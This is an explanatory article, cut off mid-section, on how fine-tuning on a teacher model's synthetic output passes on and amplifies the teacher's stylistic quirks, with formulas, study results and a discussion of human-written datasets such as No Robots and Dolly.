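# How synthetic fine-tuning data passes on and amplifies a teacher model's quirks, and what human-written examples do about it

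## What is synthetic fine-tuning data, and what is a teacher's quirk?

Synthetic fine-tuning data is text written by one language model and used to train another. A developer collects prompts, has an existing model (the teacher) answer them, and trains another model (the student) on the pairs of prompts and answers. The method is cheap and produces capable assistants, but it also passes on habits the developer never asked for, such as the teacher's stock phrases and usual answer length. Some habits even become more frequent in the student than they were in the teacher. The student also gets no practice with the kinds of cases the teacher never wrote. The usual remedy is to mix in human-written data, meaning examples whose answers people wrote without a model's draft. The human share is the fraction of the mixture that people wrote.

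### The training objective

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about Germany and Italy. This example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook on the training that follows pretraining (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback).

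Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns such a model into one that answers. It is further training on pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer that precedes token $t$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this number smaller, which means raising the probability of each token of the target answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference is that in SFT trainers usually mask the prompt, so that its tokens add nothing to the sum and the model learns to write answers but not questions.

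The sum counts every token in the same way, whether it carries content or only phrasing. In "The capital of France is Paris", one word carries the fact and the other five are one way of putting it, yet all six add to the loss. If the target had opened with "Great question!", training would have pushed up the probability of those tokens too. The model therefore learns style along with substance, and it can learn style quickly. In an exercise in The RLHF Book, the reader fine-tunes a small pretrained model on human-written examples and prints its answers as training proceeds. At the start the model rambles and repeats the prompt; after a few hundred steps it gives concise answers and stops.

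When a teacher wrote the targets, SFT is a form of distillation, the transfer of one model's behaviour to another. An older form trains on the teacher's token probabilities instead of its text. In the notation above, with $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $V$ for the set of all tokens, the loss that Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, gives for it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{token}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k \in V} q(k \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

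Suppose the teacher gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of an answer, "Yes" 0.3, and everything else 0.1 combined. A student trained on these probabilities gets all of them from a single example, while a student trained on text gets only the word the teacher happened to write and needs many examples to learn the proportions.

The two losses are closely related. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's distribution over whole answers, but that requires summing over every possible answer, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Lambert describes a practical approximation that replaces the whole distribution with a single answer to which the teacher assigns high probability. The formula then reduces to exactly the SFT loss on that answer.

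He also splits the underlying quantity, the cross-entropy between teacher and student, into two parts:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first part, the teacher's entropy, does not depend on the student, so training can only reduce the second part. The second part measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and it is zero when the two are the same.

A student with unlimited capacity, trained on unlimited text sampled at the teacher's natural frequencies, would open 60 per cent of its answers with "Certainly", as the teacher does. The training objective therefore leads to inheritance, a change in the student caused by which teacher wrote its data. Amplification, where a habit becomes more frequent in the student than in the teacher, needs some further cause.

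Most developers who use someone else's model as a teacher train the student on text the teacher wrote. Any model can learn from another model's text, but matching the teacher's probabilities often requires both models to share a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).

### From human demonstrations to model-written ones

The first widely known assistants of this kind learned from people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors through a screening test and had them write example answers to prompts. Some prompts came from users of OpenAI's test interface, and the contractors wrote others. The SFT stage used about 13,000 training prompts. In two further stages, the contractors ranked model outputs and the researchers trained the model against a predictor of those rankings. The result was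 InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that followed instructions.

Such demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) cut the human contribution to 175 tasks, which the researchers and their labmates wrote. At each step, a program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from a pool, six written by humans and two by the model, as examples for writing new ones. GPT-3 then supplied inputs and answers for the new instructions. A filter dropped any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, on which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3. The teacher and student were the same model, so this is an early case of own-model data, meaning training answers that the student generates.

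On a benchmark of 119 unfamiliar tasks, fine-tuning raised GPT-3's score for word overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, text-davinci-001, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues left out newer versions because those had probably been trained on the test tasks. One of the researchers checked 200 instances of the fine-tuning data and found only 58 per cent of the outputs acceptable. Wang and colleagues remark that most of the faulty outputs still had the right format or were partly correct, which probably explains much of the gain. Untuned GPT-3 tended to produce repetitive text and often failed to stop at the right point, and a model with those faults can learn a lot from well-formatted answers even when they are wrong.

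A few months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) applied a simplified version of the recipe with a stronger teacher. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with the same 175 seed tasks, collected 52,000 demonstrations for under $500, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them in three hours. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The five student authors did the rating themselves on a fairly small set of prompts, and they acknowledged that the test was limited. Alpaca had learned its teacher's style more thoroughly than its accuracy. They reported that it made up facts noticeably often, even compared with text-davinci-003, and gave the example of it naming Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital.

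Datasets have since grown much larger. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert puts Alpaca at about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 (an open collection from 2024) at about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3 (a 2025 set for reasoning models) at about 10 billion. He dates the change in quality to the arrival of GPT-4-class models. Earlier models were not reliable enough to write or check training data.

Lambert writes that "synthetic generation has largely won" for instruction data, because a strong model now writes better answers than most human writers can supply at scale. He makes an exception for the hardest reasoning problems. The picture is more mixed for rankings of model outputs. Academic studies find that model-made rankings do about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still guard their human rankings as a competitive advantage. Benchmarks and ground-truth labels still need people. This is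 one practitioner's summary, not a survey, but Lambert has no obvious reason to slight human data, since he co-authored No Robots, one of the best-known human-written datasets.

On-policy distillation, the latest shift, blurs the line between the two kinds of distillation. In ordinary SFT, the student learns to continue text that the teacher began, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token, so the teacher's preferences still shape the student. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models that used new forms of distillation.

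### No Robots and Dolly

Experiments that compare human and model-written answers need a stock of human ones, and two public datasets from 2023 have supplied much of it.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 instructions and answers written by skilled annotators, 9,500 for training and 500 for testing. Its makers modelled the set on InstructGPT's dataset. Open-ended generation makes up 45.6 per cent of both No Robots and the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues tabulated. Question answering without a source text accounts for 12.4 per cent of each, and brainstorming for 11.2 per cent. In effect, No Robots contains human-written answers to the kinds of requests people were sending OpenAI's models in about 2022. It has 350 examples of coding and 190 of information extraction, but no category for refusals or tool calls.

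Two popular tests of chat models use a judge model to grade other models' answers. Hugging Face warns in the card that such judges give higher scores to models distilled from OpenAI's GPT series. A student trained on No Robots may therefore score below one trained on synthetic data for reasons that have little to do with quality. Hugging Face recommends human evaluation as well.

Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competing models. To avoid this restriction, the data company Databricks trained Dolly 2.0 on more than 15,000 prompts and answers written by its own staff, whom it told not to use generative AI. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Free Dolly*, gives the number of employees as 5,000. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports the company's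 claim that Dolly 2.0 was the first open-source model to combine human-generated instruction data with a licence for commercial use.

The contributors were Databricks employees with other jobs, not professional annotators. Databricks kept the guidelines short so that more of them would finish, and acknowledges in the dataset card that this may have made the data less consistent. Human-written data has quirks too, since some of the reference passages that contributors copied from Wikipedia still contain bracketed citation numbers, which Databricks advises users to remove. Databricks also suggests giving the employees' prompts to a large model as examples, to generate millions more in the manner of Self-Instruct.

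"Human-written" thus covers quite different things. A result obtained with Dolly tells us about hurried colleagues and may not carry over to paid specialists.

### Tics, habits and blind spots

A quirk is a habit that is characteristic of one model's output and that the task does not call for. The second condition excludes habits the student should learn, such as closing every block of computer code with the correct bracket.

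The simplest quirk is a tic, an overused word or phrase. The RLHF Book, illustrating how the Tülu models format a conversation, prints a reply to "How are you doing?" that begins "I'm just a computer program, so I don't have feelings". One reply does not establish overuse, but this is the kind of stock sentence that nobody asked for and that a model can add to many conversations. Tics are fairly easy to catch because you can count them.

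Other quirks consist of what a model does and not of any particular words. Length is the standard example. Taori and colleagues observed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and put this down to the short answers of text-davinci-003. A chattier teacher would presumably have produced a chattier student. Hedging is another such habit, and it shows that synthetic data is not the only source of quirks: Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's faults, although people had written its demonstrations. (Its later training on rankings may be to blame; the observation does not separate the stages.)

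A blind spot is a kind of case that the teacher handles wrongly or never produces. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues found one when they had GPT-3 invent exercises in detecting grammatical errors, and it usually wrote sentences that contained no error. Each exercise could be sound and the collection still nearly useless, since a student could do well on it by answering "correct" every time. Finding such a gap requires comparing the whole set with the cases that users will bring, because it doesn't show in any single example. Wang and colleagues fixed this one without human-written answers by reversing the order of generation for classification tasks, so that GPT-3 first listed the possible labels and then wrote an input to fit each one.

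A proper test of whether a student model inherited a habit from its teacher changes the teacher and holds everything else fixed. Taori and colleagues are very likely right that Alpaca's short answers came from text-davinci-003, which also gave short answers, but they didn't compare Alpaca with a second version trained on the same prompts with answers from a wordier model. The seed tasks or the base model could therefore have contributed to the brevity.

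### The advice under test

Developers who fine-tune mainly on a teacher's output are often advised to reserve a substantial part of the mixture for human-written examples, especially of refusals, tool calls and exact formats. This is presumably because a teacher's bad habits would do the most harm there. A student that copies a teacher's refusals also copies the teacher's idea of which requests are harmful. A tool call is structured text that a model writes to run a program, such as a search engine or a calculator. In a tool call or a fixed format, a slip that a human reader would overlook can make the output unusable to the software that receives it.

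The advice is hard to trace to a source. Neither the Databricks card nor the Hugging Face card states it, and Lambert gives only part of it. He lists "mixing in real/human data" as one of four ways to avoid model collapse, the progressive narrowing that can occur when models train repeatedly on their own output. The other three are using diverse teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly for quality. In that passage he gives no figure for the human share and does not single out refusals, tool calls or formats. Collapse is also a different problem from inheriting a teacher's quirks, because it builds up over successive rounds of training, while a student can pick up a teacher's tic in a single round. In his lecture, Lambert calls collapse "an outdated worry".

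Two of his other remarks come closer, though both concern human and AI feedback (judgments of model outputs) rather than demonstrations. He cites work in which the best results came from sending a selection of difficult items to people and the bulk to a model. This resembles the advice because it uses human effort where models are weakest, but it selects items by difficulty rather than type. He also describes human data as noisy with little bias, and synthetic data as clean with considerable bias, which ends up "systematically represented in the data". If the same holds for demonstrations, a quirk is this kind of bias, and collecting more answers from the same teacher would not average it away.

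The human-written datasets No Robots and Dolly also lack categories for refusals and tool calls. Blending either dataset into a synthetic mixture therefore tests the effect of human prose in general, and the more specific advice about refusals and tool calls needs separate evidence. Lambert reports that there are many hypotheses about whether human data gives a developer finer control over a model in a real product, but that nobody has studied the question.

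## Which of a teacher's habits does the student take over?

In principle, a student could take over any habit that shows up in its teacher's text, but how much it seems to take over depends a good deal on how one measures it. Someone who compares a few answers side by side will notice "Certainly!" and miss a sentence structure the model overuses. Researchers have therefore mostly started with a cruder test of whether a program can identify which model wrote a text.

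### Telling models apart

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In a similar test with four smaller open models, telling the models to be brief lowered accuracy only from 96.3 to 93.0 per cent, and telling them to use plain text lowered it to 91.4.

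Sun and colleagues altered the chat models' texts and retrained the classifier after each change to find out which features identify a model. Accuracy was still 88.9 per cent after they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, so word choice alone is enough to identify the source of most texts. Shuffling the letters reduced accuracy to 39.1 per cent. A much simpler classifier, which used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs, reached 85.5 per cent. Its largest weights were on transitions and fillers: "certainly", "such as" and "overall" for ChatGPT, "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Formatting also helps to identify the model, since accuracy was 73.1 per cent when they replaced every word with a placeholder and kept only the headings, lists, bold type and similar features.

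They also had another model, GPT-4o mini, rewrite the answers. Accuracy was 91.4 per cent on paraphrases and 91.8 per cent on Chinese translations. The translation result is more telling, because a Chinese translation keeps hardly any of the original words, while a paraphrase can keep many. The translation still preserves the choice of what to include, in what order and in how much detail. Accuracy was 58.1 per cent even on summaries, which discard most of that.

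Such traits are easier to detect in some tasks than in others. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with eight models, where chance is 12.5 per cent. The classifier was right 95.3 per cent of the time when the prompts asked for an argument or advice, but only 35.9 per cent when they asked for a text to be rewritten and 39.4 per cent when they asked for supplied sources to be combined. There were only 40 prompts of each kind, but the gap is large, and it makes sense that models differ less when the prompt supplies most of the content.

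### Changing the teacher and nothing else

Recognisable models need not produce recognisable students. Sun and colleagues tested this in two fine-tuning experiments that mirror each other.

In one experiment, researchers trained two different students on the same teacher's output. They fine-tuned the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. Fine-tuning cut a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, where chance is 50.

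In the other, they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and another on answers from Gemma 2 9B, using the same prompts for both. This comparison was missing for Alpaca. A classifier separated the two copies with 98.9 per cent accuracy, almost as well as it separated the teachers (99.9 per cent).

Two copies of a model can drift apart somewhat by accident. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on identical data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A classifier identified the right model 46.1 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance, so a distinct signature doesn't prove that a model had a distinct teacher. The two experiments are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but chance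 differences this small could hardly account for 98.9 per cent.

The experiment with two teachers shows that the students differ, but Sun and colleagues only infer that each one carries its own teacher's traits. Showing this directly requires matching a student to its teacher among several candidates. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. They used four small base models, three teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and two sets of mathematical prompts to produce 24 students, and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models. They also included a fourth model, which had taught none of the students, among the candidate teachers.

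Choosing the candidate whose text most resembled the student's was a poor way to identify the teacher. Using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, this method was correct in 95.3 per cent of comparisons when the teacher was Llama, but in only 11.2 per cent when it was Qwen and 3.4 per cent when it was GPT-OSS. A method that nearly always chose Llama would produce much the same pattern.

What worked was to measure how far the student had moved. For an answer $y_T$ written by candidate teacher $T$, the score is

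$$f(T) = \ell_R(y_T) - \ell_S(y_T)$$

where $\ell_S$ is the student's average loss per token on that answer and $\ell_R$ is the loss of a reference model, here the base model before fine-tuning. Suppose Llama's answers cost the base model 0.9 per token and the student 0.8, while GPT-OSS's answers cost them 1.6 and 1.1. The student still finds Llama's text more predictable in absolute terms, but it has moved by 0.1 towards Llama and by 0.5 towards GPT-OSS, so GPT-OSS is the likelier teacher. With this score, Rawat and colleagues identified the true teacher of all 19 students. They also saved a student's state every 16 training examples, and found that 32 examples were enough to identify the teacher.

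A student may start from its base model's habits and shift part of the way towards the teacher's, which would explain why plain similarity failed and the corrected score succeeded. A developer who compares the student's answers only with the teacher's may therefore conclude that the student took over little, when a comparison with the base model would show a clear shift.

The strength of the signature also varies between teachers. Rawat and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the leading candidate teacher had to beat the runner-up by a margin fitted on other students. All 12 students of GPT-OSS and Qwen passed, but only one of Llama's seven did. The researchers suggest that teachers that write out their reasoning leave a stronger signature, but acknowledge that three teachers are too few to confirm this.

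In the study by Rawat and colleagues, students inherited a habit that no developer would ask for and few would notice by reading. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models do. The researchers fine-tuned four students on o1's output, then measured how much the loss on fresh o1 answers rose when plain ASCII codes replaced those characters. After correction for the reference model, the loss rose by 0.057 to 0.073 per token for the four students, and by at most 0.037 for models with no known link to o1. The test used only 100 prompts.

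### Grammar, actions and later training

A student can also pick up its teacher's sentence patterns, regardless of the words in them. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the short answer is" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. To profile each candidate teacher, they counted every run of three, four or five labels and averaged the counts over its answers. They discarded the 15 per cent of patterns that varied least among the candidates.

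For a student $S$ and a candidate $T$, the score over $N$ prompts is

$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

Here $\delta_i(S,T)$ is the distance between the student's answer to prompt $i$ and the candidate's profile, $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance of the other candidates' answers to that prompt from the same profile, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. The correction keeps a candidate with very ordinary grammar from appearing to be every student's teacher. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher, but the method doesn't pick one if the second-lowest score is too close to the lowest.

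Jang and colleagues tested the method on students with the same design as Rawat and colleagues'. It found the right teacher for 18 of the 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of the 19 trained on conversation. When they removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the method identified no other model as the teacher. They also checked the patterns directly by picking the ten most characteristic runs of labels for each candidate. Students of that teacher used those runs markedly more than other students did, whichever base model they started from.

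Developers usually train a model further after SFT, which might remove these habits. Jang and colleagues examined twelve public models that various groups had built on two small students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Ten of the twelve had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training with no new R1 answers, and the other two had been trained on more R1 answers. From a list of ten candidates, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, on both mathematical and conversational prompts. It also correctly rejected R1 for the two base models. This perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because every positive case has the same teacher and there were only two negative ones. A wider check is more persuasive. Across thirteen public training histories with five teachers, the models' grammar became more like their teacher's during SFT and remained closer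 to it at every later stage than it had been before SFT.

Jang and colleagues report that further SFT can make the earlier teacher impossible to identify by any method they tried. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to dilute a teacher's habits with other data, although a habit may persist in a form that a grammar-based detector misses.

A student may also take over its teacher's habits of action. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on records of Claude repairing software. The student used every type of action that Claude used but spread its choices less evenly, with an action entropy 0.41 bits lower. The paper suggests that copying the teacher's procedure may help the student succeed. The evidence for this is thin, because the student's successful runs shared only slightly more of the teacher's action patterns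 than its failed runs did (0.204 versus 0.193). The paper also compares only one pair of models, so a common set of tools could explain some of the overlap.

Students still differ from their teachers despite these shared habits. Modarres and colleagues could tell three distilled models from their teachers with 74.6, 77.9 and 99.6 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent.

### Counting a tic

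Classifiers pick out the habits that distinguish models from one another, but developers often want to find the habits that models share. If all five chat models overuse a phrase to the same degree, the phrase won't help a classifier tell them apart, but it will still irritate users. Finding such a phrase requires comparing the models' text with human writing.

A simple measure is the over-representation ratio. For a phrase $w$, let $c_T(w)$ be the number of times it occurs in $N_T$ teacher answers and $c_H(w)$ the number of times it occurs in $N_H$ human answers to the same prompts. Then

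$$R(w) = \frac{c_T(w)/N_T}{c_H(w)/N_H}$$

If a phrase occurs 40 times in 10,000 teacher answers and twice in 10,000 human ones, the teacher overuses it by a factor of 20.

Differences in answer length and a small human count can both distort the ratio. If the teacher's answers are three times as long as the human ones, the phrase has three times as many chances to appear, and counting per word lowers the ratio from 20 to about 7. The human count of two could easily have been one or five, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 5 to well over 100. The phrase is clearly a tic, but the figure of 20 is too imprecise to rely on. If people never used a phrase, the ratio is undefined, and the usual remedy is to add a small constant to both counts.

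The ratio describes only the teacher. Showing that a student inherited the habit requires the same count for two students that differ only in their teacher. Suppose the phrase appears 35 times in 10,000 answers from this teacher's student, and 5 times in 10,000 answers from an otherwise identical student of another teacher. The difference of 30 is then due to the teacher. If the first student's count were 60, it would exceed the teacher's own 40, which would be amplification, the problem behind some OpenAI models mentioning goblins too often.

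### When students move away from the teacher

The studies discussed so far looked for resemblance and found it. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024), an early systematic study of the subject, instead measured a range of traits before and after fine-tuning to see which ones changed and in what direction, and its results are messier.

LLaMA 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B each answered the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, which were not chosen to bring out any particular trait. Three students (the same two models and LLaMA 2 13B) then trained on each set of answers for one pass, which gave six student–teacher pairs. In two of these pairs, the student trained on its own answers. These two serve as controls, because any change in them comes from the fine-tuning itself and not from another model's habits.

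Training barely changed general benchmark scores, but answer length more than doubled both when Mixtral learned from LLaMA 2 7B and when LLaMA 2 7B learned from Mixtral. Simple imitation cannot explain both results, because Mixtral averaged 148 tokens per test answer before training and LLaMA 2 7B averaged 196, so each student ended up well above its teacher's average. Models trained on their own answers became slightly briefer, so the lengthening evidently came from training on another model's text. The teachers' training answers may have been longer than their test answers, because they responded to different prompts.

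Toxicity rose by at least 8 per cent in five of the six students. The largest increase, about 40 per cent, was in Mixtral trained on LLaMA 2 7B's answers. But Mixtral also became more toxic when trained on its own answers, by 9 per cent on one measure and 16 per cent on another. Shimabucoro and colleagues point to an explanation from earlier work, that fine-tuning on ordinary helpful data can make a model forget some of its safety training. If so, part of the rise does not come from the teacher's habits.

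Social bias, measured by how far a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions, mostly fell instead. LLaMA 2 13B became less biased in most categories. Its disability bias score rose by 80 per cent after training on the 7B model's answers, but only from 7.71 to 13.88. In some cases a student's bias fell even though its teacher was more biased than the student had been before training.

So students did not always move towards their teachers, and a developer cannot predict a student's profile by measuring the teacher's. This is compatible with the near-perfect detection results, because Rawat and colleagues and Jang and colleagues measured wording and sentence structure, which the training loss pushes towards the teacher token by token. Toxicity and bias show up on special test prompts unlike anything in the Alpaca data, so the student saw no examples of how its teacher would handle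 them.

Training on a teacher's answers also changed which answers the students preferred. Shimabucoro and colleagues had the models judge which of two answers was better. After LLaMA 2 7B trained on Mixtral's answers, its agreement with Mixtral rose by 13.2 per cent, the largest increase they found. Its agreement with human raters also rose, by 4.6 points, while Mixtral's agreement with human raters fell by 9.9 points after it learned from the weaker LLaMA 2 7B. Students also chose answers from their teacher's family of models more often. Mixtral chose LLaMA-based answers 43.8 per cent of the time after learning from LLaMA, up from 39.4. The base model still affected a judge's preferences more than the training data did. Even so, these results are a reason to avoid grading a student with a judge that had the same teacher, and they support Hugging Face's warning about judges that favour models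 distilled from OpenAI's GPT series.

### Choosing which traits to pass on

If the choice of training answers changes a student in unplanned ways, a developer might plan the change. Shimabucoro and colleagues call this active inheritance. For each prompt $x$ they collected a set $Y$ of candidate answers, scored every candidate with a function $f$ that measures one chosen trait, and trained the student only on the winner:

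$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y' \in Y} f(x, y')$$

For an unwanted trait such as toxicity, they took the lowest score instead. The scoring function can be anything that returns a number, including a word counter, because training never has to differentiate it. The method also doesn't need access to the teacher's probabilities.

The selection method was tested on one answer per prompt from each of five models and compared with choosing among the five at random. This random baseline is essential for interpreting the results.

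| Trait | Student | Before | Random choice | Chosen for trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | LLaMA 2 7B | 196 | 344 | 326 |
| Answer length (tokens) | Mixtral 8x7B | 148 | 303 | 321 |
| Lexical diversity | LLaMA 2 7B | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Lexical diversity | Mixtral 8x7B | 55.5 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Toxicity | LLaMA 2 7B | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Toxicity | Mixtral 8x7B | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

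Selection contributed almost nothing to the gain in length, which was more than 100 per cent for Mixtral. Random answers increased length nearly as much, and for LLaMA they increased it more. But picking the least toxic candidate cut toxicity by more than a third, while random answers left it roughly unchanged or made it worse. Selection had an intermediate effect on lexical diversity, a measure of how varied the vocabulary is. The gain in diversity rose from 8 per cent with five candidates per prompt to 42 per cent with 25.

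Selection also worked with a single teacher. Choosing from ten answers per prompt, all from LLaMA 2 7B, raised Mixtral's lexical diversity from 55.5 to 79.4, compared with 67.7 when the answers were chosen at random. One model's answers therefore vary enough to move a student some distance from that model's average.

Selecting examples this way is an alternative to human-written data for any habit that a developer can name and score, but it does little for habits that nobody has thought to measure. Shimabucoro and colleagues warn that selecting for one trait may shift others that they did not track. For instance, a filter that favours varied vocabulary could favour a teacher that tends to use rare words.

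### Style and ability

Alpaca's mixture of fluent answers and invented facts was part of a wider pattern. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that open models trained on a proprietary model's output improved in style, persona and following instructions, but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. (A student that takes on its teacher's persona can even claim to be the teacher.) Crowd workers comparing the answers had trouble seeing the difference. The paper concludes that a company's real advantage is a powerful base model, and that anyone with an equally good one can copy a rival's manner cheaply.

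The training loss plausibly explains the imbalance. A stock opening or favourite sentence pattern recurs in thousands of examples, each pushing the student the same way, while a fact such as the capital of Tanzania may come up once or never. This fits Rawat and colleagues' finding that 32 examples are enough to reveal the teacher, since so few examples can't teach a student much mathematics.

Later results have narrowed that conclusion. Of the 24 students that Rawat and colleagues trained on mathematical prompts, 19 improved on their base models, so a student can gain ability from its teacher, at least in a domain that the training data covers. They also cite work showing larger gains when the teacher is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers and so gives the student practice in the intermediate steps as well as the result. Better base models have presumably helped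 too, as one would expect from the 2023 paper. But five students did not improve, and the paper's warning against mistaking a convincing tone for competence still applies.

A student trained on its teacher's reasoning picks up the teacher's habits along with it. Rawat and colleagues correctly identified R1 as the teacher of seven public models when they scored the models on R1's full output, but didn't identify it for any of the seven when they scored only its final answers. Those models had trained on the reasoning, so the result doesn't establish that a student trained only on final answers would avoid picking up its teacher's style. But it suggests that a developer who checks only the final answers for inherited quirks will miss many of them.

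## Why can a habit become more frequent than it was in the teacher?

Copying alone cannot make a habit more frequent in the student than it was in the teacher. The increase has to come from something else, such as how the developer samples or filters the teacher's answers, or how many times the whole process repeats. A habit can also become more frequent overall by spreading to requests where the teacher never showed it.

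### How the answers are sampled

When a model writes, a separate program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The program can pick at random in proportion to them, but developers often make the choice less random by lowering the temperature, a setting $T$ that changes the probability $p_i$ of each token to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones rarer. The teacher in the earlier example opens 60 per cent of its answers with "Certainly", 30 per cent with "Yes", and the rest with various other words. At a temperature of 0.5 the formula squares the probabilities, to 0.36 and 0.09 with almost nothing left for the other words, so "Certainly" opens about 80 per cent of the training answers. A perfect student learns to use it at that rate when sampled at $T = 1$. If the developer then runs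 the student at 0.5 as well, the formula squares the probabilities again and the rate reaches about 94 per cent. Measurements of amplification should therefore sample teacher and student at the same temperature, since otherwise part of the difference comes from the temperature.

Truncation has a similar but milder effect. Nucleus sampling, a common form of truncation, keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.9. For this teacher, it would keep "Certainly" and "Yes", and "Certainly" would rise from 60 to 67 per cent.

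Both settings favour whatever is already the likeliest choice, so they can explain a stock opening that takes over but not, in general, a rare word that becomes common. A word that opens one answer in a thousand becomes rarer still at low temperature. (A word can be rare overall and still be the likeliest choice at one particular point in a sentence, and there a low temperature would help it.)

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, measured how much the sampling method matters when the process repeats. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to complete sentences taken from the web, starting with 20,000 human-written examples. In each round they added 5,000 more, 4,000 of them written by the latest model, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original GPT-2 on the whole collection. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition, because repetitive completions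 tended to be full of them.

With nucleus sampling, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Beam search also started from a higher average, so it had raised the count before any model-written text entered the training data.

Their explanation depends on whether a model's outputs keep the proportions of its training data. Suppose a set of photographs shows twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A program that always picks the likelier label will call everyone a nurse, and the next dataset will contain only nurses in place of two-thirds. A program that picks labels at random in the right proportions will keep the two-thirds. If training never moves the measured habit by more than $\delta$ from its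 level in the training data, and $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset does, then the total drift stays below

$$\frac{m+n}{m}\,\delta = \frac{\delta}{h}$$

however many rounds follow. Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of human-written and model-written examples added per round, and $h$ is the human share of those additions. With a human share of 20 per cent, the drift can reach at most five times $\delta$. The beam-search models exceeded even this limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, and they point out that nothing guarantees a small $\delta$ for a method that always looks for the most probable output.

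The drift can also make a trait less frequent. A toxicity detector flagged 23 per cent of the original text as toxic, but only 14.5 per cent of the first model's completions. With beam search, that figure fell further over the 13 rounds, to 11.5 per cent.

### Selection by a reward or a judge

Developers often have the teacher generate several answers to a prompt, then train only on the one that a judge model or scoring program rates highest. If answers with a particular habit tend to score higher, the habit becomes more common in the training data than in the teacher's ordinary output.

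Suppose a share $p$ of the candidate answers contains a tic, and those answers are $k$ times as likely to survive selection as the others. Among the survivors, the share is

$$\frac{kp}{1-p+kp}$$

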